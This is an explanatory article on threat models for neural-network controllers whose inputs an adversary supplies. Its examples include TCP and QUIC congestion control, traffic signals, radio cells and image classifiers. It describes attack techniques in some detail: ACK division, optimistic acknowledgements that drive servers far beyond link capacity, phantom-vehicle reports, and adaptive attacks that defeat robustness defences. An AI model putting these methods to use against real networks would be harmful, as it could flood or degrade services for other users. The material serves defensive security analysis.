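# Worst-case threat models for learned controllers whose observations an attacker can manipulate

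## What is a learned controller, and who supplies what it observes?

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that repeatedly reads measurements of a system and chooses the next action to take on it. Researchers have built them to set how fast a computer sends data across the internet and to decide which radio cell serves which phone. The usual test of a learned controller is its average performance under realistic conditions. A worst-case threat model replaces those conditions with an adversary who may feed the controller any measurements that the receiving system will accept as valid. The designer then has to show that nothing bad happens, whatever the adversary sends.

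Defending a controller against worst-case manipulation of its observations is demanding, and it would be pointless for some systems, such as one that reads a thermometer inside a locked cabinet, where no adversary controls the readings. But many controllers get their measurements from equipment that belongs to someone else, so it matters a good deal who supplies them.

### The control loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a chemical works or a network link. The plant's true condition at step t is its state, x_t. The controller has no direct access to x_t. It gets an observation, o_t, which is whatever a sensor or another machine reports about the state. The trained function is the policy, π, and it turns the last few observations into an action, u_t:

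u_t = π(o_{t-k}, ..., o_t)

The action moves the plant to its next state:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

Here f covers everything that determines how the plant responds, including unmeasured influences such as other people's traffic on a shared link. The new state produces a new observation, and the policy acts again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the plant and therefore later observations.

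These two equations do not require o_t to reflect the state x_t, since the policy depends only on observations and f depends only on the state and the action. A worst-case threat model drops the separate assumption that o_t reflects x_t. If an adversary writes o_t, the policy still computes the same function as in testing and the plant still responds to actions as before, but the actions now depend on what the adversary sent.

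### Congestion control

A computer sends data across the internet in packets, typically of up to about 1,500 bytes. The receiving computer replies with acknowledgements, short messages that confirm which packets arrived. The round-trip time is the delay between sending a packet and getting its acknowledgement. When senders put more data into a link than it can carry, the excess waits in a queue and round-trip times grow. Once the queue is full, the link discards packets, which the sender counts as loss. Congestion control means choosing a sending rate that uses the link without overloading it. The sender typically has no explicit information about the link's capacity or about competing connections (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*), so it has to choose its rate using the acknowledgements.

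Congestion control has traditionally used handwritten rules. *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) specifies them for TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. The sender keeps a congestion window, which caps the amount of unacknowledged data. After a fast start, the window grows by roughly one packet per round trip while acknowledgements of new data keep arriving. The sender treats three duplicate acknowledgements as evidence of a lost packet and cuts the window to about half of the data in flight. If a timer runs out first, the sender cuts the window to a single packet. Since a full window goes out in about one round trip, the sending rate is roughly the window divided by the round-trip time. For example, a window of 100 packets and a round trip of 50 milliseconds give a rate of about 2,000 packets per second.

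Such rules treat every loss as a sign of congestion, which is often wrong. Jay and colleagues found that CUBIC, Linux's default version of TCP, failed to fill a 30 Mbit/s link that dropped 1% of packets at random. A policy with some memory can do better, because loss from congestion rises with the sending rate and random loss does not. *Fair-Aurora* (2026), a comparison of ways to make learned controllers share a link fairly, reports that Jay and colleagues' controller achieved 93% utilisation on a link of varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points above CUBIC.

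That controller is Aurora. It divides time into short intervals and adjusts the sending rate at the start of each. For every interval the sender computes three numbers from the acknowledgements:

- the latency gradient, or how quickly latency is rising or falling
- the latency ratio, which is the mean latency in this interval divided by the lowest mean latency of any interval so far in the connection
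- the sending ratio, which is packets sent divided by packets acknowledged

Jay and colleagues chose slopes and ratios over absolute milliseconds so that the policy would transfer from one link to another. On a link with no queue and no loss, the slope is near 0 and both ratios are near 1.

A small network, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, takes a short history of these triples and outputs a single number, a. If a is positive, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a; if a is negative, it divides the rate by 1 − 0.025a. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and about 28 such outputs in a row double it. In training runs with histories of one to ten intervals, controllers given two intervals eventually did about as well as those given ten, but controllers given only one did not learn a comparable policy in the time allowed.

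As Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) describe in *C3*, Orca keeps CUBIC and puts a learned policy on top. CUBIC makes the fine adjustments. At longer intervals, the policy outputs a number a between −1 and 1 and sets the window to 2^(2a) times CUBIC's window, so it can shrink that window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold. The policy's six inputs are average throughput, loss rate, average queueing delay, the number of valid acknowledgements, the time since the last report and a smoothed round-trip time.

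The receiver supplies most of what these controllers observe. The sender knows how many packets it sent and when, but the receiver decides how many acknowledgements to return and when, so it can influence all three of Aurora's inputs. Of Orca's inputs, only the time since the last report comes entirely from the sender's own clock. CUBIC, the handwritten half of Orca, sets its window using the same acknowledgements, so it can't serve as an independent check on the learned half. Machines along the path can also delay or discard traffic in either direction. Network engineers already know about these problems, and Allman and colleagues include rules against receivers that send misleading acknowledgements to inflate a sender's window.

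### What training rewards

Nobody told Aurora what to do with its three numbers. Jay and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each step. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. Aurora's reward was

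10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. An interval with 300 packets per second, 0.1 seconds of latency and 1% loss scores 3,000 − 100 − 20 = 2,880. Delayed effects matter here, since sending too fast now fills a queue that overflows later. With γ at 0, so that only the immediate reward counts, training failed to produce a useful policy; 0.99 gave the best results quickly.

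The E in that formula is an average, so a rare disaster may barely change it. Suppose a policy does something disastrous on one connection in a million, and that the disaster subtracts a thousand times the reward from an ordinary connection. The expected reward falls by about 0.1%, too little to notice on a training curve. The training run may well never include such a connection, in which case the algorithm has nothing to correct. Yang and colleagues attribute bad decisions they found in Orca to this problem, because its designers trained it on a large but finite number of traces that did not cover some inputs. More testing can expose flaws but cannot establish that none remain, as Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) stress in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*.

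A failure rate of one in a million may be acceptable in ordinary use. It is not reassuring when an adversary picks the inputs, because it measures how often the bad case occurs by chance, and an adversary who finds that case can produce it every time.

Aurora's simulator also had no receiver that could send false acknowledgements. It represented each packet only by its sender, its latency and whether the link had dropped it. That drop status determined whether an acknowledgement came back, so every acknowledgement in Aurora's training was true.

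### Radio cells and aircraft

A second example comes from mobile networks that use Open RAN, a design that lets an operator run control programs from different vendors on a shared controller. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) reports that these programs act on telemetry from phones on timescales of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and that deep reinforcement learning has become the dominant way to build their policies. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues, 2024) studies a program that decides which cell serves which phone. Each phone measures the power of the reference signals from nearby cells and reports the measurements to its own cell, which passes them to the controller. The program uses them to estimate how much data each link could carry, scores the possible connections with a neural network and picks the connection with the highest score. The plant is the group of cells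 and phones, and the phones supply the observations.

Balakrishnan and colleagues identify three places where an attacker who doesn't supply the figures could still alter them. A jammer near a phone can distort the measurement, so that a phone that is working properly reports a wrong number. An intruder can rewrite the reports on their way to the control program, or an attacker who has taken over that program can change the network's inputs directly. The attacks in the study add only a limited amount of noise at each of these places, but a phone running altered software would not be bound by that limit.

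In aircraft collision avoidance, onboard equipment queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend. Researchers have trained neural networks to choose this advice. The state includes the true positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the plant includes the pilot, who may respond late or not at all. The choice between climbing and descending depends on the other aircraft's altitude, but the controller receives only the altitude that aircraft's transponder reports. The controller's operator neither owns nor inspects the aircraft that supplies this observation.

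### Noise, unfamiliar conditions and attack

Random noise can harm a controller's performance even though nobody chooses it to cause harm. Yang and colleagues added uniformly random noise of at most 5% to the queueing delay that Orca received. Orca kept its window small even when the noisy reading implied low delay, and it left much of the link idle. Engineers can still estimate how often noise will cause problems by measuring its distribution and repeating the run many times.

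A controller can also fail when its observations are accurate, if its training never covered the conditions it meets. Aurora trained on a network with one sender, one receiver and one link, as *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes, while the internet has many of each. Eliyahu and colleagues note that the standard guarantees about generalisation assume that training and use draw on the same distribution, and that they don't hold when the two differ significantly. Aurora trained on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbit/s and worked well up to 128 Mbit/s, but it did badly on links with 1 millisecond of latency after training on 50 to 500 milliseconds. Jay and colleagues attribute this to packet processing, which added about 1 millisecond of noise that the simulator lacked. That is plausible because an extra millisecond changes the latency ratio by 2%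 on a 50-millisecond link but doubles it on a 1-millisecond link.

One remedy they suggest is to detect when conditions stray far from the training range and fall back on a handwritten protocol. That could work on an unusual network, but it is much less promising against an attacker who can report the values of a healthy link (0, 1 and 1).

An attacker chooses observations with an aim, and engineers can no longer rely on probabilities to describe them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes a system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The last two require a probabilistic model of the disturbances. Nobody has a credible model for an adversary who studies the controller and then picks its inputs, which leaves only the question of whether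 any sequence of inputs makes the system fail.

An adversary can also change the network itself and leave the measurements accurate. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) test both kinds of attack in *CCLab*, a framework in which a second learned agent works against a congestion controller. The agent either alters the controller's input directly, which changes o_t but not the plant, or varies conditions such as bandwidth, which changes the plant that o_t accurately reports. Chen and colleagues regard tampering with the input as a diagnostic and changing the network as the more realistic threat. That seems right for an outsider who can only add traffic to the link. It is less convincing for a dishonest receiver, which can tamper with the input through the acknowledgements it normally writes.

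### Safety properties and threat models

A safety property requires the plant's state x_t to stay outside a set B of bad states at every step. For two aircraft, B might contain every state in which they are closer than some minimum distance. Requirements about duration fit the same form if the state includes a counter. For example, Eliyahu and colleagues say a congestion controller should not keep its rate too low for too long while network conditions are excellent. If the state counts consecutive low-rate intervals, B contains every state in which that count has reached its limit.

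The property has to be about x_t rather than o_t. Yang and colleagues give the example of a rule that a controller should not enlarge its window when queueing delay has stayed high for some time. This rule is sensible when the measurements are accurate, but it refers to the reported delay, so if an attacker falsifies the measurements, a policy can obey the rule while the queue overflows.

A threat model describes the capabilities that a designer assumes an attacker has. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) defines the term similarly and adds that a threat model should also rule some threats explicitly out of scope. Its default for the internet assumes that the attacker controls the communications channel almost completely but that the computers at either end are sound. This excludes a dishonest receiver, which is one of those computers.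 Cryptographic authentication can stop a stranger on the path from forging acknowledgements, but not a receiver that holds the keys. A threat model for a learned controller therefore has to identify who supplies each observation and state what an attacker could make that party send. The admissible set contains every observation sequence that the attacker could produce within the protocol's rules, and the safety property must hold for all of them.

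## What can an attacker report without breaking the protocol?

A designer can work out the admissible set by starting with every sequence of observations that the controller's inputs could hold, then removing those that the receiving system would reject or that this particular attacker cannot send. Sometimes so few remain that a researcher can try them all.

### Building the set

The Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, is one such case. This software times the lights at a junction using the position and speed that cars report by radio. Its planner is a handwritten optimiser, but it observes and acts in the same kind of loop as a learned controller. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) asked what a single dishonest vehicle could do to I-SIG.

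I-SIG first discards any message that places the vehicle outside the mapped junction. It then converts each accepted position and speed into an arrival time, in whole seconds from 0 to 130, at one of eight signals. An attacker's vehicle can therefore appear in the planner's table in 131 × 8 = 1,048 ways. Chen, Yin and colleagues tested all of them on 873 simulated traffic snapshots. In 99.9% of the snapshots, at least one entry increased the total delay, by as much as 68.1%. The most damaging entry was a vehicle due to arrive very late. The planner planned only two stages ahead, so it could serve each signal only once and held the light green for that vehicle while other queues waited.

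For a single planning decision, that search is conclusive because it covers every entry the vehicle can make. It scales poorly, since ten consecutive decisions already allow about 10^30 sequences.

The next filter is authentication. The Department planned a certificate system under which every vehicle signs its messages, so that nobody can send messages in another vehicle's name. This system removes none of the 1,048 entries, because the dishonest vehicle signs them with its own certificate.

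Other rules compare a message with earlier ones or with the receiving system's own records. A server that uses QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, numbers its packets and can reject an acknowledgement for a number it has never sent. A traffic controller could reject two position reports that show a car moving 200 metres in one second. Each report would be acceptable alone, so this kind of rule restricts sequences of observations rather than single ones.

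Physical laws can also tie one reading to another. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of three electricity meters, where the current through the first divides between the second and the third. The readings must satisfy m_1 = m_2 + m_3, and a gateway drops those that don't. Suppose the true readings are 30, 10 and 20 amperes. An attacker who controls only the second meter has to report 10. An attacker who controls the first two can report 45 and 25, and one who controls all three can choose any two readings and calculate the third. In general, an attacker who controls r meters bound by k independent equations can choose r − k readings freely, and can also exploit any deviation the gateway tolerates for measurement noise.

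To put the filters together, let y_t be the observation that honest equipment would have delivered at step t, and let C be the set of channels that the attacker can write. A sequence o_1, ..., o_T is admissible if at every step

- o_t has a valid format and lies within the accepted ranges
- o_t passes the receiving system's checks against earlier messages and its own records
- o_t satisfies the physical equations that the receiving system checks, within its tolerance
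- o_t equals y_t on every channel outside C

C accounts for authentication, which restricts who can write to which channel. The set of reports an attacker can send also changes as the plant runs, because the controller's actions change the state, which changes y_t. What an attacker can send at step 50 therefore depends on the 49 actions before it.

The set of reports an attacker can send includes every report the software accepts, even an implausible one such as a queue of 40 cars at three in the morning. A limit that sounds reasonable doesn't shrink the set unless something enforces it. An attacker's ignorance doesn't shrink it either. Ignorance makes a harmful message harder to find, but a crude guess may work just as well.

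Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, trained a controller for a simulated junction in Cologne. The controller observes the queue length and the front vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes. The attacker could only add phantom cars, at most 20 per lane, to the two lanes of its own approach. The average wait was about 5 seconds without an attack. It rose to 15 or 16 seconds when the attacker trained an imitation of the controller and optimised its reports against that imitation. It rose to about 17 seconds when the attacker used the controller's actual weights, and also when the attacker knew nothing about the controller and always reported the largest allowed queue. When the attacker had the weights and could also raise or lower any of the 16 inputs, the wait reached about 56 seconds.

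The limits on the reports mattered far more than the attacker's knowledge. But the cap of 20 cars per lane came from the experimental setup rather than the protocol, so a safety argument could rely on it only if the receiving software enforced it.

### How a receiver can speed up its sender

In the classic demonstration, *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999) showed that a receiver could make an ordinary TCP sender transmit arbitrarily fast by sending acknowledgements that the sender accepts. The attacks exploited the standard's own rules, so they did not depend on a programming error in any one version of TCP.

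The simplest example is ACK division, in which a TCP receiver acknowledges one packet in several parts. At the start of a connection, the sender adds one packet to its congestion window for each acknowledgement of new data. If the receiver acknowledges the first packet once, the window grows from 1 to 2. But TCP acknowledgements refer to byte positions, and the protocol doesn't require the receiver to acknowledge a whole packet at once. A receiver that has the whole packet can truthfully acknowledge the first third, then the second, then the last. The sender counts three acknowledgements, and its window grows to 4 after one round trip. If the packet holds 1,460 bytes and the receiver acknowledges them one at a time, the window grows to 1,461 packets.

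Another attack uses duplicate acknowledgements. A receiver that gets packets after a gap keeps acknowledging the last byte before the gap, and the sender treats each repeat as a sign that one more packet has left the network. After the third repeat, the sender halves its window, then adds a packet for every further repeat so that data keeps flowing while it repairs the loss. A standard duplicate doesn't identify the packet that prompted it, so the receiver can fabricate any number of them, and the sender transmits as fast as they arrive.

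A receiver can also acknowledge data that is still on its way, which is called an optimistic acknowledgement. The sender then measures a round trip shorter than the real one, grows its window faster and doesn't detect losses. The receiver risks missing some data, since the sender won't resend an acknowledged packet, but a web client can request the missing part again. An attacker who only wants to flood a network doesn't need the data. *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* puts the worst-case amplification at 30 million times the attacker's bandwidth, when the attacker sends optimistic acknowledgements to many servers in parallel.

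Savage and colleagues also redesigned the protocol to remove these attacks. The sender puts a nonce, a random number used once, into every packet. To acknowledge data, the receiver must return the sum of the nonces up to that point, which it can't calculate if a packet is missing. A duplicate acknowledgement must return the nonce of the packet that prompted it, so the sender can credit each packet once. The sender also grows its window according to how much data the receiver has acknowledged, rather than how many acknowledgements it sent. With these changes, a misbehaving receiver can only slow its own transfer.

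These attacks worked because the TCP sender acted on messages from a party with an interest in the outcome and could not check them. They did not need a flaw in a neural network, since TCP's window rule is handwritten. A trained policy that replaced this rule would receive the same messages and be equally unable to check them.

A trained network may even weaken the repair. The guarantee that a lying receiver can only slow itself depends on a rule under which late or missing acknowledgements never raise the rate, and a trained network need not follow such a rule. Aurora, for example, compares current latency with the lowest latency so far in the connection. If the true round trip is 50 milliseconds and the receiver holds every acknowledgement for another 50, Aurora records a minimum of 100. As a queue builds up, the receiver shortens the hold by the same amount. The measured round trip then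 stays at 100 milliseconds, and Aurora receives the figures of an idle link (0, 1 and 1) until the queue adds more than 50 milliseconds of delay. Every acknowledgement is true and would carry a correct nonce.

Hardly anyone used the nonces. Navarre and Bonaventure (2025), in *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, note that the proposed extensions to TCP were not adopted. A later, narrower nonce checked whether receivers honestly reported congestion marks. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's standards, retired it in *Change RFC 3540 "Robust Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Signaling with Nonces" to Historic* because it had never come into wide use, although it worked as specified.

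The fixes to TCP are partial. Allman and colleagues recommend that each acknowledgement enlarge the window by no more than the data it newly covers, so that three partial acknowledgements of one packet count as one packet. The IETF's draft on loss recovery, *Proportional Rate Reduction* (2025), still caps the credit for duplicate acknowledgements to guard against misbehaving receivers.

Optimistic acknowledgements still work against some QUIC servers. Navarre and Bonaventure tested 16 servers and found that 11 numbered their packets consecutively, which lets a client predict the numbers and acknowledge packets before they arrive. Their client, on a 5 Mbit/s link, acknowledged each packet that arrived along with a growing number that hadn't. One server's sending rate reached 1.5 Gbit/s, 300 times the link's capacity. The server closed the connection when the client acknowledged a packet that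 hadn't been sent yet.

A check for unsent packets is therefore not enough, because a client that times its acknowledgements well will pass it. Cloudflare's *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025) describes a remedy in which the server skips packet numbers at unpredictable points. With a window of 100 packets, the next gap falls between 70 and 219 packets ahead. A client that acknowledges everything in advance will soon acknowledge a skipped number. Like the nonce, the gap's position is something the client can learn only by receiving the packets. This removes most optimistic acknowledgements from the admissible set, although a client can still cheat between gaps.

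### Other systems that react to traffic

*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) examines several systems that, like congestion control, make decisions based on network traffic. Most of them are handwritten rather than learned. The paper sorts attackers by their position in the network. A host attacker controls one or more computers and whatever they send or receive. A man in the middle sits on a link and can record, delay, drop, alter or inject traffic there, but cannot break encryption. An operator attacker controls the whole network, including its configuration. All three know everything about the target except secrets such as cryptographic keys.

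A host attacker can defeat Blink, a program for routers that detects broken paths faster than ordinary routing does. For each block of destination addresses, Blink monitors a sample of 64 flows, or streams of packets between two computers. If half of them start to resend packets, it treats the path as failed and diverts the traffic. Anyone can send packets that look like retransmissions, even without a working connection to the destination. Getting enough flows into the sample is harder. Blink assigns flows to 64 cells, replaces a flow that ends or sends nothing for 2 seconds, and clears the whole sample every 8.5 minutes. The attacker keeps its flows active, so each one that gets a cell stays there until Blink clears the sample.

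The probability that a given cell holds a malicious flow by the end of that period is

p = 1 − (1 − q_m)^(t_B/t_R)

where q_m is the fraction of flows that are malicious, t_R is the average time that a legitimate flow keeps its cell and t_B is the time between clearings. The exponent is roughly the number of times a cell would change hands. Meier and colleagues took t_R = 8.37 seconds from recorded internet traffic and set q_m at 5.25%. With t_B = 510 seconds, a cell gets about 61 draws. It stays clean only if every draw picks a legitimate flow, which has probability 0.9475^61, or about 0.04. So p is about 0.96, and the attacker can expect to hold about 62 of the 64 cells when it needs 32.

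By this formula, the expected count reaches 32 after about 108 seconds. Meier and colleagues give an average of 172 seconds, and about 200 seconds in their simulations, both well within the 510 seconds available. Five per cent of the traffic to a popular destination is a lot to generate, but they judge that a small botnet, a network of hijacked computers, could do it.

Pytheas tunes video streaming using reports from viewers' devices about how well their video plays. An attacker can send false reports, and Pytheas has no independent record of what a viewer saw to check them against. It makes one decision for each group of similar viewers, such as customers of one internet provider, so if a botnet reports poor quality from inside a group, Pytheas may lower the video quality for everybody in it.

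PCC, a congestion controller, tries sending slightly faster and slightly slower, then moves towards whichever rate gave the better mix of throughput and loss. A man-in-the-middle attacker can drop just enough packets in each trial to make the two results equal. PCC then repeats the comparison with larger steps, up to 5%, and its rate swings by 5% either way without settling. Across many connections to one destination, these swings could cause large fluctuations in traffic there.

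Some of the remedies that Meier and colleagues suggest would further restrict the admissible set. Blink could check whether retransmissions arrive when they would after a real failure, given the usual round-trip times. An attacker would then have to know the round-trip times of other people's connections, which are hard to find out. Pytheas could separate out a few clients whose reports differ sharply from the rest of their group. That should work against a handful of lying clients, but not against a botnet that makes up most of a group.

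### False reports and real conditions

In the PCC attack, the measurements are accurate, because an attacker on the path really did drop the missing packets. An attacker's position in the network therefore doesn't determine whether the controller receives false observations. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of learned control in mobile networks, separates attackers by what they change.

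The truthful attacker changes the plant's state x_t but lets the equipment report it correctly, and the observation o_t still matches x_t. For example, someone who owns several phones can deliberately put them in bad radio conditions, and the phones will accurately report a poor signal. The channel attacker can write any values to a limited set of channels, so o_t no longer matches x_t. The infrastructure attacker, such as an intruder inside a base station, changes how the plant responds or how its sensors work, which means the designer's equations no longer describe the system.

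The truthful attacker and the channel attacker match the two kinds of attack that Chen and colleagues test in *CCLab*.

These attackers require different defences. Against a truthful attacker, the admissible set contains only accurate readings, but the designer must allow for a more hostile plant. Al-Eryani argues that a monitor with a verified fallback contains this attacker, because the monitor receives accurate readings and can step in before the state becomes dangerous. That seems right if the fallback acts quickly enough. A learned policy with no monitor lacks this protection, as Aurora's trouble on 1-millisecond links showed. Al-Eryani's theorems about corrupted measurements cover only the channel attacker and don't apply once an attacker has altered the infrastructure.

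ACK division and holding back acknowledgements are hard to classify because the receiver misleads the sender without stating anything false. Both belong with the channel attacker if the test is whether an observation differs from what honest equipment would have delivered. The definition of the admissible set therefore compares o_t with y_t rather than testing whether each message is true.

The same split helps to identify trusted channels, which are measurements that the stated attacker cannot forge. In a mobile network, phones report some figures, while the base station calculates others itself, such as the share of its radio capacity in use or the number of connections it has admitted. An attacker who controls only phones can change the base station's own figures by sending real traffic but cannot forge them, so they are trusted channels against that attacker, though not against an intruder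 in the base station.

### Why authentication doesn't make a report true

A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures therefore remove an outsider's forgeries from the admissible set, but the outsider can still delay or discard messages.

A valid signature doesn't establish that a message's content is correct. In the I-SIG attack, the dishonest vehicle uses its true identity and its messages pass every cryptographic check. Chen, Yin and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this. The attacker can take over the radio unit that signs the messages, or feed it false speed and position data from elsewhere in the car, in which case the unit works as designed but signs false data. With a truthful attacker, the phone's report contains nothing false to detect, because the attacker actually caused the condition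 it describes.

Encryption can make a dishonest endpoint harder to catch. QUIC encrypts its acknowledgements, so a firewall between client and server cannot read them. Navarre and Bonaventure found that the volume of traffic from their attacking client also looked normal, so only the server could have noticed the attack.

Nonces and skipped packet numbers do more than a signature because the sender puts a secret into the packet, and returning that secret is evidence that the packet arrived. It's hard to see an equivalent for a phone's signal strength or the number of cars in a lane, since the controller sends nothing whose return would show that the report is accurate. The alternative is to check the report against another source. Meier and colleagues suggest combining many independent inputs or probing the network to verify a signal, but they note that probing delays the decision and that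 it is hard to be sure no single attacker can manipulate two supposedly independent signals. At a junction, a wire loop under the road would detect cars regardless of the radio messages, but Saleh and colleagues consider junctions that lack such sensors and so rely on radio reports.

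## How does this differ from standard adversarial robustness evaluation?

Most research on fooling neural networks concerns image classifiers. The standard test for those classifiers gives an attacker much less freedom than a dishonest receiver or phone has, so a learned controller's good score on the same kind of test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Clean inputs and small changes

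An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a network gets it wrong. To measure how well a classifier resists such inputs, a researcher uses an attack to alter test images with known classes, keeping each within a fixed distance of the original. All the inputs within that distance of a clean image make up its perturbation ball. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still gets right under the strongest attack tried.

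A perfect attack would give the exact value. Let z_1, ..., z_n be the clean images, c_i the correct class of image z_i, g the classifier and ε the radius of the ball. Exact robust accuracy is then

(1/n) Σ_i 1[g(z) = c_i for every z with ‖z − z_i‖ ≤ ε]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). The most common distance is the largest change to any one of those numbers, and the usual radius is 8/255, so an attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice a change that small.

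The small radius also lets the researcher score an altered image without asking anyone to label it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the correct class stays the same throughout a small enough ball. A search over all possible images would need the correct class for each one, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn.

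Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

But an attack can also miss a harmful change that exists, so the share of images on which attacks fail is only an upper bound on exact robust accuracy. Researchers report this bound because nobody expects a method that calculates the exact value quickly for large networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer.

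### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier gives less weight to the correct class. PGD starts from a point in the ball and repeats one update:

z ← P(z + α · sign(∇L(z, c)))

The gradient ∇L shows whether increasing each of the 3,072 numbers would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection P then pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from its clean value. After many rounds, the researcher checks whether the classifier's output has changed.

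PGD sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examines a classifier so confident that the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel. PGD had no direction to follow, so the classifier looked robust. Dividing the classifier's final scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of its decisions, and gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

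Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth searches by trial and error without using gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence, which is probably right.

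RobustBench is also a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published models. In its CIFAR-10 table for a radius of 8/255, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0% under attack. A 2018 network by Madry and colleagues, who popularised training on PGD's altered images (adversarial training), scores 44.04% under attack. The top entry, from 2024, was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images and scores 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. It was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026), which collected all 98 robust models from this table, found none newer than 2024.

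The best model in the table still misclassifies about one in four images when they are changed in ways that are hard to see. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best RobustBench score is 42.66%.

These scores apply only to one ball. Another common ball limits the total size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) instead of the largest single change, and a model trained for one ball may do badly in another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the worst-case gap across distance measures averages 23.5 percentage points over ten models.

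### Why attacks adapt to the defence

Many published defences looked strong because they disabled the attack without fixing the classifier's errors. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding randomness or by passing the image through a step that has no derivative. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

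One of their methods handles steps without a derivative. The attack runs such a step normally when it computes the classifier's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. The approximation can be as crude as assuming that the step returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for the attack to work over many rounds.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence's designers should assume the attacker knows how it works, and they consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack refutes a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

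In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then defeated thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way. The researchers who proposed these defences had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

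One of the thirteen defences keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input switches many values on or off, so the gradient doesn't predict the effect of a larger change. On RobustBench, a network with this defence has 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a more persistent search. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

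In a newer case, researchers added an operator called MeanSparse to the model now at the top of the leaderboard. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the operator lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original model.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis, but this conclusion may not hold for long. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break image defences without human help and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of its time.

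The same caution applies to controllers. If a controller with an input filter withstands false observations designed for the unfiltered version, that is very weak evidence that it is robust.

### The two claims

Even if a tester had a perfect adaptive attack and could measure robust accuracy exactly, the score would support a different kind of claim from the one a controller's designer has to defend.

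A robust accuracy of s means:

*for a fraction s of the sampled inputs z_i, and for every z within ε of z_i, g(z) = c_i*

The worst-case claim about a controller is:

*for every starting state x_0 in X_0, every admissible sequence o_1, ..., o_T and every step t up to T, x_t is not in B*

Here X_0 is the set of starting states that the designer allows, and B is again the set of bad states.

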